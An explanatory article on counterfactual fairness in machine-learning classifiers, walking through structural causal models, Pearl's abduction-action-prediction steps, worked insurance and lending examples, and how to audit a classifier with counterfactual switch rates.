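# Counterfactual fairness for classifiers: testing a model by abduction, action and prediction

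## What does it mean to ask how a classifier would have treated the same person in another group?

An automated decision about a person is counterfactually fair if that person would have received the same decision had they belonged to another group, such as another race or sex. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues proposed this standard in *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017) for the programs that insurers, lenders, employers and police forces use to sort people. They based it on a theory of causation developed largely by the computer scientist Judea Pearl.

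"Counterfactual Fairness" gives an example from car insurance. An applicant drives a red car, and the insurer's program charges her more because drivers of red cars have had more accidents. In her racial group, red cars are popular with careful and reckless drivers alike. The program has no record of her race, but she can still ask whether it would have quoted her the same price if she had been of another race. To answer her, someone has to decide whether she would still be driving a red car.

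### The question a court asks

American courts ask a similar question in employment discrimination cases. A standard reference is *Carson v. Bethlehem Steel Corporation* (1996), a ruling by the 7th Circuit, a federal appeals court. Cathy Carson, who was white, claimed she was fired during probation because of her race, although the supervisor who fired her and the worker who replaced her were also white. The trial court thought her claim failed at the outset because her replacement was white. The appeals court disagreed, writing that a court must ask if the employer would have acted in the same way "had the employee been of a different race", or of another age, sex, religion or national origin, "and everything else had remained the same". Carson still lost, because the company described her as a mediocre worker who could not get along with colleagues and she had too little evidence that race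 was the real reason.

The judges explained, in a phrase taken from the Supreme Court, that laws against discrimination "protect persons, not classes". They gave the example of a hypothetical employer that keeps black workers who rank in the top quarter of the staff and white workers who rank in the top half. A black worker at the 60th percentile would lose a job that a white worker of the same rank would keep. Hiring another black worker would restore the firm's racial make-up, but the person it dismissed would be no better off.

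In the textbook *Causal Inference in Statistics* (2016), Pearl, Glymour and Jewell quote the Carson directive and point out that it concerns the individual plaintiff, where a statistician might have expected a comparison of populations. They also point out that it is counterfactual, meaning that it concerns what would have followed from a condition that did not hold. The same court still uses the test. In an opinion on FindLaw that cites a case from 2022, it again asks what the employer would have done had the plaintiff been of a different race or ethnicity.

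### Classifiers, and what deleting the attribute leaves behind

A classifier is a function that uses recorded facts about a person to estimate something unknown, such as whether that person will repay a loan. In *Classification*, a chapter of their textbook on fairness, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2023) write $X$ for the recorded facts, or features, $Y$ for the unknown outcome, and $\hat{Y} = f(X)$ for the classifier's output. Many classifiers first reduce the features to one number, the score, and then compare it with a threshold. For example, body mass index (weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres) is a score, and a clinic turns it into a classifier by flagging everyone above 30 as at risk of diabetes.

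The protected attribute, $A$, is the characteristic that should not affect the decision. Which characteristics deserve protection is not a mathematical question, and Kusner and colleagues take the choice as given.

Leaving $A$ out of the inputs doesn't prevent a classifier from using the same information, because other features can reveal it. Researchers call this approach fairness through unawareness, and any function of $X$ alone satisfies it. Barocas and colleagues mention that visits to the website Pinterest once had a slight correlation with being female in the United States. One such correlation reveals very little, but the many in a whole browsing history can together reveal a person's gender fairly reliably. A classifier that relied on $A$ may well learn almost the same function from substitutes when it is retrained without $A$. In lending, the classic substitute is the applicant's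 postal district. *A causal framework for discovering and removing direct and indirect discrimination* (2016) treats it as a "redlining" attribute because race affects loan approvals through it.

A different approach ignores the inputs and compares the outputs. Demographic parity requires a classifier to give a positive result at the same rate in every group:

$$P(\hat{Y} = 1 \mid A = 0) = P(\hat{Y} = 1 \mid A = 1)$$

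Anyone with a list of decisions and group memberships can check whether the rates are equal, but equal rates don't rule out treating individuals badly. Barocas and colleagues imagine a company that hires carefully from one group and carelessly from the other, at the same rate. A well-qualified applicant from the second group may lose out to a less qualified one, and comparing the rates won't reveal it. The hypothetical employer in the Carson opinion illustrates the same problem, since the new hire restores the group's numbers but does nothing for the worker who was dismissed.

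### A causal model of the insurance case

The insurance applicant's question needs an account of how race, cars and accidents are connected. A structural causal model is such an account in the form of equations. Kusner and colleagues, following Pearl, define it as a triple $(U, V, F)$:

- $V$ is the set of observed variables.
- $U$ is the set of background variables, unobserved causes that nothing in $V$ influences.
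- $F$ is a set of functions, one for each observed variable, which compute that variable from its direct causes in $V$ and from background variables.

In the red-car example there are three observed variables: race ($A$), the car ($X$) and the accident rate ($Y$). Kusner and colleagues suppose that an unrecorded trait, aggressive driving, leads people both to prefer red cars and to have more accidents. Members of one racial group buy red cars more often but are no more aggressive than anyone else. With invented numbers, and with $X$ as a score that is higher the redder the car, the equations might be

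$$A = U_A, \qquad X = 2A + U_D, \qquad Y = U_D$$

where $U_D$ is the driver's aggressiveness and $U_A$ is whatever determines race.

The graph of a model has an arrow from each variable to every variable whose equation contains it. Here arrows run from $A$ to $X$, from $U_D$ to $X$, from $U_D$ to $Y$ and from $U_A$ to $A$. The descendants of $A$ are the variables one can reach from it by following arrows forwards. In this model, the car is a descendant of race but the accident rate is not. The graph shows which variables depend on which but, unlike the equations, not by how much.

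An intervention replaces one equation with a fixed value and leaves the others unchanged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) illustrates this with a gas grill. Normally the gas level and the igniter determine the flame, and the flame determines how well the meat cooks. Suppose the gas is on high and the meat would come out well done. If someone forces the flame to low, regardless of the gas level and the igniter, the meat comes out rare but the gas stays on high. An intervention changes only the descendants of the variable it sets. In the insurance model, replacing the first equation with $A = 0$ can change the car but not the driver's aggressiveness or her accident rate.

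Pearl writes the result as $Y_{A \leftarrow a}(u)$, the value $Y$ would take had $A$ been $a$, for a person with background $u$. To find it, one replaces the equation for $A$ with $A = a$, substitutes $u$, and solves. If the applicant has $A = 1$ and $U_D = 1$, her car scores 3 and her accident rate is 1. Had she belonged to the other group, her car would have scored $X_{A \leftarrow 0}(u) = 1$, and her accident rate would still have been 1. Setting $A$ to its actual value changes nothing, so $X_{A \leftarrow 1}(u)$ is 3, the score the insurer observed.

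If the insurer adds a surcharge whenever $X$ is above 2, the applicant pays it. She would not have paid it in the other group, although she would have been just as safe a driver. The rule doesn't use race, but using race would help remove this difference. Kusner and colleagues show that in a linear model of this kind, predicting accidents from race and car together is equivalent to predicting them from aggressiveness. With the numbers above, $X - 2A$ is 1, which is her true aggressiveness, and a price based on that figure would not depend on her group.

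When a modeller changes a person's race, "the same person" means someone with the same value of $U$, the background variables the modeller has chosen. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell let each value $u$ stand for one individual, reasoning that a person's characteristics, taken together, identify that person and determine every variable in the model. Silva (2024), who helped devise the criterion, objects in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* that $u$ then serves as both a label for a person and the value of a random variable, and that two people could share a value. In the insurance model, for example, any two applicants of the same race and the same aggressiveness are interchangeable.

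### Three levels of question

*Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (Pearl, 2018) sorts questions about cause and effect into three levels: association, intervention and counterfactual. Whether drivers of red cars have more accidents is a question of association, which accident records are enough to answer. Whether accidents would fall if the state had every red car repainted is a question about an intervention. (In the model above they would not, because $Y$ does not depend on $X$.) Whether this particular driver, who did crash, would have crashed in a grey car is a counterfactual question, because it asks how something that has already happened might have gone differently. A model that can answer questions at the third level can also answer those at the first two, but the reverse does not hold. According to *Bounding Causal Effects and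 Counterfactuals* (2025), each step up requires strictly stronger assumptions or data.

Experiments can answer questions at the second level but no higher. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell explain why with the example of a driver who took a surface street, Sepulveda Boulevard, instead of the freeway and spent an hour getting home. The question is how long the freeway would have taken that night. A trial that randomly assigns drivers to one road or the other gives an average time for each road, but no driver can take both at once. The freeway average is not an adequate substitute, because the hour on Sepulveda is evidence about that particular evening. Traffic may have been heavy because of a brush fire, for example, and a sensible estimate for the freeway has to take that evidence into account.

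They make the same point with an artificial trial of an after-school programme, using a model to calculate both exam results for each of ten students, which no real experimenter could observe. The first student would score 1.05 standard deviations above the mean without the programme and 1.95 with it. This student is assigned to the group without it, so the experimenter records only the 1.05. The programme raises every student's score by 0.90. The trial estimates the effect at 0.68, and with more students the estimate would approach 0.90, but each student would still have one result missing. Race poses a further problem because no one can assign it at random, and some critics doubt that changing it makes sense even in a model.

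Silva places demographic parity, which compares groups, at the first level, where the data are enough to check it. Counterfactual fairness concerns individuals and belongs to the third level, so any conclusion about whether a classifier meets it depends on assumptions that experiments alone cannot confirm.

### The criterion in words

Kusner and colleagues call a decision fair to a person if it would not change in a counterfactual world where that person was a member of another demographic group. They presented this as the first explicitly causal approach to fairness, though they noted that another team had independently used causal models in the field in a different way. They tested it on predictions of success in law school. The criterion applies to the prediction $\hat{Y}$ and not to the outcome $Y$, because the outcome may itself reflect prejudice. A record of who defaulted on loans,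 for example, may reflect employers' refusal to hire members of some group, and a lender that predicts defaults perfectly will pass that prejudice on.

Counterfactual fairness holds the background variables fixed and lets the features change. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, reads "everything else" in the Carson directive differently. He takes it to keep an applicant's qualifications at their actual values, so a court asks only whether sex or race influenced the hiring decision directly, whatever effect it may have had on the qualifications. *Fair Inference On Outcomes* (2017) reads the clause the same way. On this reading the insurer passes, because an applicant whose race is changed but who keeps the red car still pays the surcharge. Any classifier that does not take $A$ as an input would also pass, so unawareness is enough. If the car can change along with her race, the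 surcharge disappears and the insurer fails. Choosing between these readings is partly a moral question about which effects of race a decision may legitimately reflect.

In the model, a driver from the other group with an equally red car ($A = 0$ and $X = 3$) has an aggressiveness of 3 and three times the accident rate. Comparing prices with that driver would be simpler than working out the counterfactual, but Kusner and colleagues warn against it because two people can share the same features for different reasons. Some later work accepts a version of this comparison for convenience. *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* (2026), on credit decisions, starts from counterfactual fairness, notes that accurate causal graphs are difficult to build, and instead matches applicants to their nearest neighbours on merit. This avoids the graph, but it compares two similar people rather than the same person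 in two groups.

Valério, Zerva and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty*, keep to the original question. In their example, based on the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, a tax authority uses a model to estimate the probability of fraud from income. Bob is a local with a high income and a low fraud score. Under their assumptions, his income would have been lower if he had been an immigrant, and they ask whether his score would still have been low. They infer Bob's background variables from his record, change his nationality, and recompute his income. Pearl calls these three steps abduction, action and prediction.

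## How do abduction, action and prediction test a classifier?

Pearl, Glymour and Jewell set out the three steps in *Counterfactuals and Their Applications*, a chapter of their textbook. They present them as a procedure for any deterministic counterfactual, that is, a counterfactual about one individual for whom the evidence fixes the value of every relevant variable:

1. Abduction: use the evidence about the individual to determine $U$, the background variables.
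2. Action: remove the equation for the variable in question and set that variable to the hypothetical value.
3. Prediction: use the changed equations and the value of $U$ to compute the remaining variables.

In logic, abduction means reasoning from an observation back to its explanation. The chapter describes the procedure in terms of time: abduction explains the past, action changes it just enough to make the hypothetical condition true, and prediction works out what would have followed.

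The worked example is Joe, a student in the after-school programme described earlier. $X$ is the time he spends there, $H$ is the homework he does and $Y$ is his exam score, each in standard deviations above the mean. The equations are

$$X = U_X, \qquad H = 0.5X + U_H, \qquad Y = 0.7X + 0.4H + U_Y$$

Joe has $X = 0.5$, $H = 1$ and $Y = 1.5$. What would he have scored if he had done twice as much homework? Abduction solves the equations for the unknowns:

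$$U_X = 0.5, \qquad U_H = 1 - 0.5(0.5) = 0.75, \qquad U_Y = 1.5 - 0.7(0.5) - 0.4(1) = 0.75$$

The action step replaces the homework equation with $H = 2$. The prediction step then gives $Y = 0.7(0.5) + 0.4(2) + 0.75 = 1.9$, so Joe would have scored 1.9 standard deviations above the mean instead of 1.5.

Abduction makes a large difference. A student with the same programme time, $H = 2$ and an average $U_Y$ of zero would score 1.15, less than Joe scored with half the homework. Joe's $U_Y$ of 0.75 represents whatever else makes him do well in exams, and the calculation assumes it would stay the same if he did more homework.

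The question about Bob and the tax authority has the same form. Valério and colleagues put income on a scale from 0 to 1 and suppose that $I = 0.5 + 0.2N + U_I$, where $N$ is 1 for locals and 0 for immigrants. Bob is a local with an income of 0.9, so his $U_I$ is 0.2. With $N$ set to 0, his income would be 0.7. The authority's classifier gave Bob a fraud probability of 0.2, and it passes the test in his case if it gives about the same probability for an immigrant with an income of 0.7.

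After the three steps, the auditor runs the classifier on both the original and the recomputed features and compares the outputs. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness by Combining Factual and Counterfactual Predictions*, prove that this comparison is enough if the background variables $U$ are independent of $A$, and $A$ and $X$ together determine $U$ uniquely. A predictor $f$ is then counterfactually fair exactly when $f(x, a) = f(x', a')$ for every person, where $x'$ denotes the features that person would have had under $a'$.

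### Two ways to price the red car

The insurance example shows how the test can separate two classifiers that an insurer might build from the same data. Let

$$X = 2A + U, \qquad Y = 3U$$

These are the earlier equations for the car and the accident rate, except that accidents now rise three times as fast with the driver's aggressiveness, $U$. Race is 0 or 1 with equal probability. $U$ is independent of race and has mean 0 and variance 1, so a negative value means a calmer driver than average.

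An applicant has $A = 1$ and $X = 3$. Abduction gives $U = 3 - 2 = 1$. Action sets $A = 0$, and prediction gives $X = 1$. If she had been in the other group, she would have driven a less red car, but her accident rate would still have been 3.

Suppose the insurer predicts accidents from the car alone, using least squares, the standard method for finding the line with the smallest average squared error. The slope of that line is the covariance of $X$ and $Y$ divided by the variance of $X$. The covariance is 3, because the two variables share only $U$. The variance of $X$ is $4 \times \tfrac14 + 1 = 2$. The slope is therefore 1.5, and since $X$ averages 1 and $Y$ averages 0, the line is

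$$\text{car-only score} = 1.5X - 1.5$$

The car-only score fails the test because the applicant scores 3 and her counterfactual, with $X = 1$, scores 0. If the insurer adds a surcharge to every score above 2, she pays it, but she would not have paid it in the other group.

Now suppose the insurer uses race as well. Aggressiveness equals $X - 2A$ exactly, so least squares recovers the accident rate without error:

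$$\text{car-and-race score} = 3X - 6A$$

The applicant scores $9 - 6 = 3$ and her counterfactual scores $3 - 0 = 3$. The two scores match for every driver, because $3(2A + U) - 6A$ is always $3U$. The negative weight on race cancels the part of the car's redness that is due to race, so the car-and-race score passes the test.

Kusner and colleagues prove this for any linear model of the same shape, with $X = \alpha A + \beta U$ and $Y = \gamma U$ and no coefficient equal to zero. Writing $v_A$ and $v_U$ for the variances of $A$ and $U$, the slope on the car alone is

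$$\lambda = \frac{\beta\gamma v_U}{\alpha^2 v_A + \beta^2 v_U}$$

Changing a person's race from $a$ to $a'$ moves the score by $\lambda\alpha(a' - a)$, which is never zero. For the applicant, the change is $1.5 \times 2 \times (0 - 1) = -3$. If the classifier also uses race, the weights are $\gamma/\beta$ on the car and $-\alpha\gamma/\beta$ on race, so the score reduces to $\gamma U$.

They add that any non-constant function of $X$ alone would fail, because changing $A$ always changes $X$. This is nearly right, but a score that repeated every two units of redness would pass in the model above, although an insurer would be unlikely to want one.

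Adding race to the inputs works here because race has no effect on accidents, but it can fail when the protected attribute affects the outcome. Kusner and colleagues also describe a university that predicts graduates' success, where sex affects success because of discrimination. The equivalent change to the car model would be $Y = 3U + A$. Least squares then gives $3X - 5A$, which again predicts perfectly, but the applicant scores 4 and her counterfactual scores 3.

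### Why changing one column is not enough

A tempting shortcut is to leave a person's features alone, change only the entry in the column for $A$, and see whether the output moves. Applied to the insurance applicant, it gives the wrong verdict on both scores:

| Score | As recorded ($A=1$, $X=3$) | Column flipped ($A=0$, $X=3$) | Counterfactual ($A=0$, $X=1$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car only: $1.5X - 1.5$ | 3 | 3 | 0 |
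| Car and race: $3X - 6A$ | 3 | 9 | 3 |

Flipping the $A$ column replaces the applicant with a more dangerous driver, since a driver with $A = 0$ and $X = 3$ has a true accident rate of 9. The car-and-race score therefore rises from 3 to 9 and looks badly unfair. The car-only score doesn't change, so it looks fair, as would any score that leaves out $A$.

*Sequential Conditional Transport on Probabilistic Graphs for Interpretable Counterfactual Fairness* (2024) also splits the change in a score into the part due to the flip itself and the parts due to each feature that adjusts afterwards. The shortcut includes only the first part. For the car-and-race score, the flip adds 6 and the change of car subtracts 6. For the car-only score, the flip adds nothing and the change of car subtracts 3.

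Some teaching material nevertheless presents the shortcut as the definition of counterfactual fairness. Google's *Fairness*, part of its online lessons for developers, describes a pool of 100 university applicants in which only six have a recorded demographic group. Six is too few to compare acceptance rates, so Google suggests finding two candidates from different groups whose records are otherwise identical and checking that the model treats them alike. Google calls this check counterfactual fairness. When a classifier's output depends only on $A$ and $X$, comparing such a pair gives the same result as flipping the column, and the car-only score would pass.

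The survey *Fairness and Bias Mitigation in Computer Vision* (2024) warns that changing only the sensitive attribute does not produce a counterfactual sample, because other attributes have to change with it. *A Proof System with Causal Labels (Part II)* (2025) notes that if one ignores the links between features, counterfactual fairness becomes indistinguishable from individual fairness, the older requirement that similar people receive similar predictions.

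In *Mutatis Mutandis*, Álvarez and Ruggieri (2024) name the two comparisons. A ceteris paribus comparator is the same as the complainant in everything except the protected attribute. A mutatis mutandis comparator is also adjusted for the effects of that attribute. In their example, a university that grants tenure on publications alone turned down Clara, who had 12 papers. It also turned down Mike, who had the same number, so a comparison with him defeats her claim. But Clara is a mother, and research on academic careers finds that parenthood reduces women's working time more than men's. If she published six fewer papers as a result, the right comparator is Vincent, who had 18 and got tenure.

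Álvarez and Ruggieri think the ceteris paribus comparison can be useful for finding direct discrimination, where a decision-maker uses the protected attribute itself, and that in some cases it may be the only comparison available. It is also the same as the counterfactual comparison when the protected attribute has no influence on the features. Using it is an error when the question is what the same person's record would have looked like with a different protected attribute.

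The choice matters more when $A$ has a stronger effect on $X$. Álvarez and Ruggieri tried both comparisons on records of 21,790 law school applicants, using an invented admissions rule that weights college grades at 60% and the entrance test at 40%. In their fitted equations, being non-white lowers the grade average by 0.22 and the test score by 4.64. Being female raises the grade average by 0.13 and lowers the test score by 0.61. Changing an applicant from non-white to white therefore adds about 1.99 points to the weighted total, while changing one from female to male adds about 0.17.

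They then looked for applicants whose neighbours in their own group had a higher rejection rate than a matching set from the other group. With 50 neighbours on each side, they found 61 possible cases of race discrimination when matching on the applicant's actual record and 337 when matching on the counterfactual record. For sex, the counts were 229 and 253. These results compare neighbourhoods rather than single pairs, but the pattern is what one would expect from the size of the adjustments.

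*Counterfactual Situation Testing* (Álvarez and Ruggieri, 2025) simulates a bank that approves a loan when the applicant's salary plus five times the account balance exceeds $225,000. The bank never sees the applicant's sex, but the equations that generate the data give women lower salaries and lower balances. Of 1,712 women, 376 (22%) go from rejection to acceptance when the three steps change their sex to male. Flipping only the sex column would have found none of these cases, because the bank's decision doesn't use that column.

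### The audit, step by step

To audit a classifier with deterministic counterfactuals, one needs a structural causal model, a list of people with their values of $A$ and $X$, and the ability to run the classifier on new records. The auditor does not have to see how the classifier works inside, and must have each person's $A$ even if the classifier does not use it. For a person with the record $(a, x)$, the audit goes as follows:

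1. Solve the equations for $u$, the person's background variables.
2. Replace the equation for $A$ with $A = a'$, where $a'$ is another group.
3. Recompute every descendant of $A$ to obtain $x'$, and leave the other features as they were.
4. Run the classifier on $(a, x)$ and on $(a', x')$, and record both outputs.

If there are more than two groups, the auditor repeats steps 2 to 4 for each remaining group, because the definition covers every value that $A$ can take. In step 3, the auditor must update causes before their effects. In the simulated bank, for example, the balance depends partly on salary, so the salary has to change first. To check the code, the auditor can set $a'$ equal to $a$, which should return the original record.

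The auditor can compare either scores or classes, but scores are more sensitive. *The Matrix Reloaded* (Pinto, Carreiro and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of people who score 90% in the actual world and 55% in the counterfactual one. With the usual threshold of 50%, nobody's class changes, even though the classifier responds to the change of group. The simulated bank has similar cases. One woman who earns $35,000 would have earned $50,796 as a man and had $13,852 in the account. The bank's formula would then give $120,056, a large improvement, but the bank would still reject her.

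If the scores are equal, the classes are too, provided the threshold is the same for both groups, but different scores can also give the same class. A small change in score may not matter if the only outcome is a yes or a no, and an auditor may decide to tolerate differences below some limit.

Zhou and colleagues summarise the scores with the total effect, the average absolute difference between a person's score and their counterfactual score. In the insurance model, it is 3 for the car-only score and 0 for the car-and-race score. Pinto and colleagues use the root mean square of the differences, which gives more weight to large ones. The two measures agree in this model because the car-only score changes by exactly 3 for everybody.

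For classes, the simplest summary is the switch rate, the share of people whose predicted class changes when their counterfactual takes their place. *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?* (2026) uses the same quantity under the name "counterfactual disparity". Two further rates record the direction of the change. Writing $\hat{Y}$ for the original class and $\hat{Y}^{\,cf}$ for the counterfactual one, they are

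$$\text{positive switch rate} = \frac{\text{number with } \hat{Y} = 0 \text{ and } \hat{Y}^{\,cf} = 1}{\text{number with } \hat{Y} = 0}$$

$$\text{negative switch rate} = \frac{\text{number with } \hat{Y} = 1 \text{ and } \hat{Y}^{\,cf} = 0}{\text{number with } \hat{Y} = 1}$$

"Positive" refers only to the label 1. In the insurance example, the label 1 means a surcharge, so a positive switch is bad for the driver.

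Here is an audit of the car-only score for six invented drivers, with the surcharge above 2 as before. Ada is the original applicant.

| Driver | $A$ | $X$ | $U$ | Score | Counterfactual $X$ | Counterfactual score | Surcharge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 | yes → no |
| Bea | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | −1.5 | no → no |
| Cal | 1 | 5 | 3 | 6 | 3 | 3 | yes → yes |
| Dan | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 3 | no → yes |
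| Eve | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.5 | 2 | 1.5 | no → no |
| Fay | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 6 | yes → yes |

Every score changes, but only Ada and Dan switch class, so the switch rate is two in six. Of the three drivers who start without a surcharge, only Dan gains one, and of the three who start with a surcharge, only Ada loses it. The positive and negative switch rates are therefore both one in three, and nobody could tell from those rates alone which group the insurer treats worse.

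The auditor can see the direction by calculating the rates for each group separately, as Pinto and colleagues recommend. Among drivers with $A = 1$, half of those who pay the surcharge would not pay it in the other group, and nobody would start paying it. Among drivers with $A = 0$, half of those who don't pay the surcharge would have to pay it in the other group, and nobody would stop paying it.

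Valério and colleagues calculated these rates for three common types of classifier trained on the COMPAS data, a set of court records from Broward County, Florida. The classifiers predicted whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, without using race as an input. The researchers computed counterfactuals for a test set of 1,230 defendants, using linear equations fitted to many candidate causal graphs. The figures below are averages over the graphs in which race, age and sex can influence the other features but not the reverse.

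| Classifier | White defendants predicted not to reoffend who switch when changed to Black | Black defendants predicted to reoffend who switch when changed to white |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 42.2% | 37.2% |
| Gradient boosting | 28.8% | 28.2% |
| Logistic regression | 26.5% | 39.1% |

Flipping only the race column would have produced zeros throughout this table. The switch rates depend on the causal model as well as the classifier. If the fitted equations overestimate the effect of race on, say, the number of prior convictions, the switch rates will be too high.

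### What may count as evidence

In the audit, abduction uses only a person's $A$ and $X$. It leaves out the classifier's output and the outcome the classifier is meant to predict, though an auditor might be tempted to add them.

In one of their examples, Pearl, Glymour and Jewell use the actual decision as evidence, along with the person's features and group, to calculate the probability that the decision would have been different if the person had belonged to another group. Kusner and colleagues accept this as a way to assess an existing decision process. If a manager has turned an applicant down, for instance, the refusal may be evidence of something about the applicant that is not in the file.

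They object to it as a standard for designing a classifier. The designer is still choosing how the output should depend on the person's background, so the output can't yet be evidence about that background. For a finished classifier that computes its score from $A$ and $X$ alone, using the output as evidence is harmless but adds no information, because anyone who knows that Ada has $A = 1$ and $X = 3$ can work out her score.

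A classifier makes its decision before the outcome is known. An insurer sets the price before the year's accidents happen, and a bank decides on a loan before anyone has repaid or defaulted. Kusner and colleagues allow past outcomes to help in learning the causal model, but a new applicant doesn't have one yet. Their proof for the red car includes the accident rate among the observations, but it is unnecessary there because $A$ and $X$ already determine $U$. When $A$ and $X$ leave $U$ uncertain, adding the outcome would mean judging a decision with information that nobody had when it was made.

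Joe's case is different because the question came after the exam. Ignoring his score on that exam would have discarded the best evidence of how well he does for a given amount of study.

Some audits report switch rates without following this rule or even using the three steps. Pinto and colleagues build counterfactuals by matching ranks. For example, a woman whose testosterone is in the top quarter for women becomes a man in the top quarter for men. They match separately for people with and without the outcome, such as heart disease, so the method needs cases whose outcome is already known. The method's switch rates have the same formulas as those above but do not necessarily measure the same thing.

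### Same features, different people

We can use the column flip to answer a different but legitimate question. Kusner and colleagues explain the difference with the equation $X = A + U$ and the score $\lambda U$, where $\lambda$ is any nonzero number. The score is counterfactually fair because changing a person's group does not change $U$.

Now imagine assigning everyone to $A = 1$, picking out the people who have $X = 3$, and noting their average score. Then imagine assigning everyone to $A = 0$ and doing the same. With $\lambda = 3$, the people with $X = 3$ in the first experiment have $U = 2$ and score 6. In the second they have $U = 3$ and score 9. Pearl's notation for assigning everyone to group $a$ is $do(A = a)$, and the general result is

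$$E[\hat{Y} \mid do(A = a), X = x] - E[\hat{Y} \mid do(A = a'), X = x] = \lambda(x - a) - \lambda(x - a') = \lambda(a' - a)$$

This is never zero when the groups differ, so the experiments show an effect of $A$ on the score even though each individual's score is the same in both worlds. This happens because the people with $X = 3$ in one experiment are not the people with $X = 3$ in the other. A single person with $A = 1$ and $X = 3$ has the background value $U = 2$. In the other group, her $X$ would have been 2 and her $U$ would still have been 2. Her score would have been 6 either way, so the counterfactual difference is $\lambda u - \lambda u = 0$.

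The comparison can also miss a change in a person's score. If the score is simply $X$, everyone with $X = 3$ scores 3 in both experiments and the effect is zero, but changing $A$ for the same person would lower their score from 3 to 2. When the output depends only on $A$ and $X$, the comparison is the same as the column flip, which changes $a$ and keeps $x$ fixed. This is why the car-and-race score failed the column flip and the car-only score passed.

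Comparing whole populations without holding $X$ fixed avoids this mismatch, but it yields only an average effect, which can be zero even when individuals gain and lose. Kusner and colleagues warn that a classifier could have the same approval rate under $do(A = 0)$ and $do(A = 1)$ while discriminating strongly against half the people and strongly in favour of the other half. Ruling this out requires a counterfactual claim about individuals.

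In *Sufficient Causes*, Pearl (2019) describes a game in which a player guesses the result of a fair coin toss, winning a dollar if right and losing one if wrong. Over many games, guessing heads does no better than guessing tails, so an experiment would find that the choice has no effect on average winnings. But a player who guessed heads and won can be sure that guessing tails would have lost. Abduction establishes that the coin came up heads, action changes the guess to tails, and prediction gives the loss.

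A lender could behave like the coin game. Suppose it approves women born in odd-numbered months and men born in even-numbered months, and that births are spread evenly over the year. It approves half the women and half the men, and it would still approve half if all the applicants were women or all were men, so the average effect of sex is zero. But sex does not influence a person's month of birth, so the three steps change each applicant's sex and keep the month, and every decision is reversed.

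## How does a deterministic test differ from a probabilistic one?

Ada's record led to a single answer because her race and the exact redness of her car determined her aggressiveness, $U$. Suppose instead that the insurer records only whether a car is red, and that a car counts as red when $2A + U$ is above 2. Ada is in group 1 and drives a red car, so her $U$ could be anything above 0. In the other group, she would have driven a red car only if her $U$ was above 2, and we can't tell from this record whether it was.

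A deterministic test compares a person with one counterfactual individual. A probabilistic test considers everyone the person might be, given the record, and weights each possibility by its probability. *Causal Inference in Statistics* restates the three steps for this case:

1. Abduction: start with a probability distribution over $U$ and update it with the evidence to obtain $P(U \mid E = e)$.
2. Action: replace the equation for the variable in question, as before.
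3. Prediction: use the changed equations and the updated distribution to compute the probabilities, or the average, of the result.

Statisticians call the updated distribution the posterior. If $U$ follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and variance 1 in both groups, half of all drivers have $U$ above 0 and about 2.28% have $U$ above 2. Ada's posterior is then the upper half of the bell curve, and the probability that she would still have driven a red car in the other group is $0.0228 / 0.5$, or about 5%. If the insurer adds a surcharge for red cars, she pays it now but would have had about a 95% chance of avoiding it there.

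According to *Transporting the Past* (2026), the posterior can shrink to a single point if each setting of the background variables $U$ produces a different record and the evidence includes the whole record. The deterministic test is this special case. Otherwise, the posterior generally spreads over all the values of $U$ that could have produced the evidence.

Missing evidence is one reason for the spread. If a teacher knows Joe's exam score but not his homework or his time in the programme, many different students fit the description. Features with only a few possible values have the same effect. In *Fair Data Adaptation with Quantile Preservation* (Plečko and Meinshausen, 2019), $U$ is a person's rank on a feature among people with the same values of its direct causes. Each value of a continuous feature such as salary corresponds to exactly one rank, but when a feature has few values, people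 tie and each of them could have any of several ranks.

An average over the posterior may not match any possible individual. In an example from Pearl, Glymour and Jewell, a worker's skill depends on college and professional experience. Suppose each adds one point. A worker with a skill of 1 then has either college or experience, but the record does not show which. Suppose the two are equally likely. If the worker had gone to college, their skill would be 1 in the first case and 2 in the second. The expected skill is 1.5, which no worker in the model can have.

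### Equal distributions and equal outputs

Kusner and colleagues wrote their formal definition for the general case, in which $U$ may be uncertain. Let $P_{x,a}$ stand for a probability computed from the posterior for $U$ that the record $(x, a)$ produces. Their Definition 5 calls a predictor counterfactually fair if, for every record, every output $y$ and every other group $a'$,

$$P_{x,a}(\hat{Y}_{A \leftarrow a} = y) = P_{x,a}(\hat{Y}_{A \leftarrow a'} = y)$$

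The left side is the probability of output $y$ in the person's actual group, and the right side is its probability in the other group. As *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* (2022) explains, the person's actual record stays fixed, so both probabilities are computed from the same posterior. The definition requires the two outputs to have the same distribution.

In a supplement, Kusner and colleagues also give a stricter version, their equation 4:

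$$P_{x,a}(\hat{Y}_{A \leftarrow a} = \hat{Y}_{A \leftarrow a'}) = 1$$

The deterministic test requires the two outputs to be equal for the same value of $U$, except perhaps for values whose total probability is zero. The probabilistic test is like checking that a class's marks have the same distribution in two exams, while the deterministic test is like checking that every pupil gets the same mark in both. The deterministic test therefore requires knowing how outputs in the two worlds are paired, and a structural causal model pairs them by using the same $u$ in both. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell do such calculations with a table that has one row for each $u$, adding up the probabilities of the rows in which both events occur.

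For an ordinary classifier $f(X, A)$, which computes its output from the record and uses no random numbers, the two versions are equivalent. The proof is short:

1. Take a person with the record $(x, a)$. Every $u$ that the evidence leaves possible gives the features $x$ in group $a$, because the evidence has ruled out all the others. The output in the actual world is therefore a constant, $c = f(x, a)$.
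2. The left side of Definition 5 is 1 when $y = c$ and 0 for any other $y$.
3. If Definition 5 holds, the right side is also 1 when $y = c$. The counterfactual output is then $c$ with probability one, which is what equation 4 requires.
4. In the other direction, two outputs that are equal with probability one must have the same distribution.

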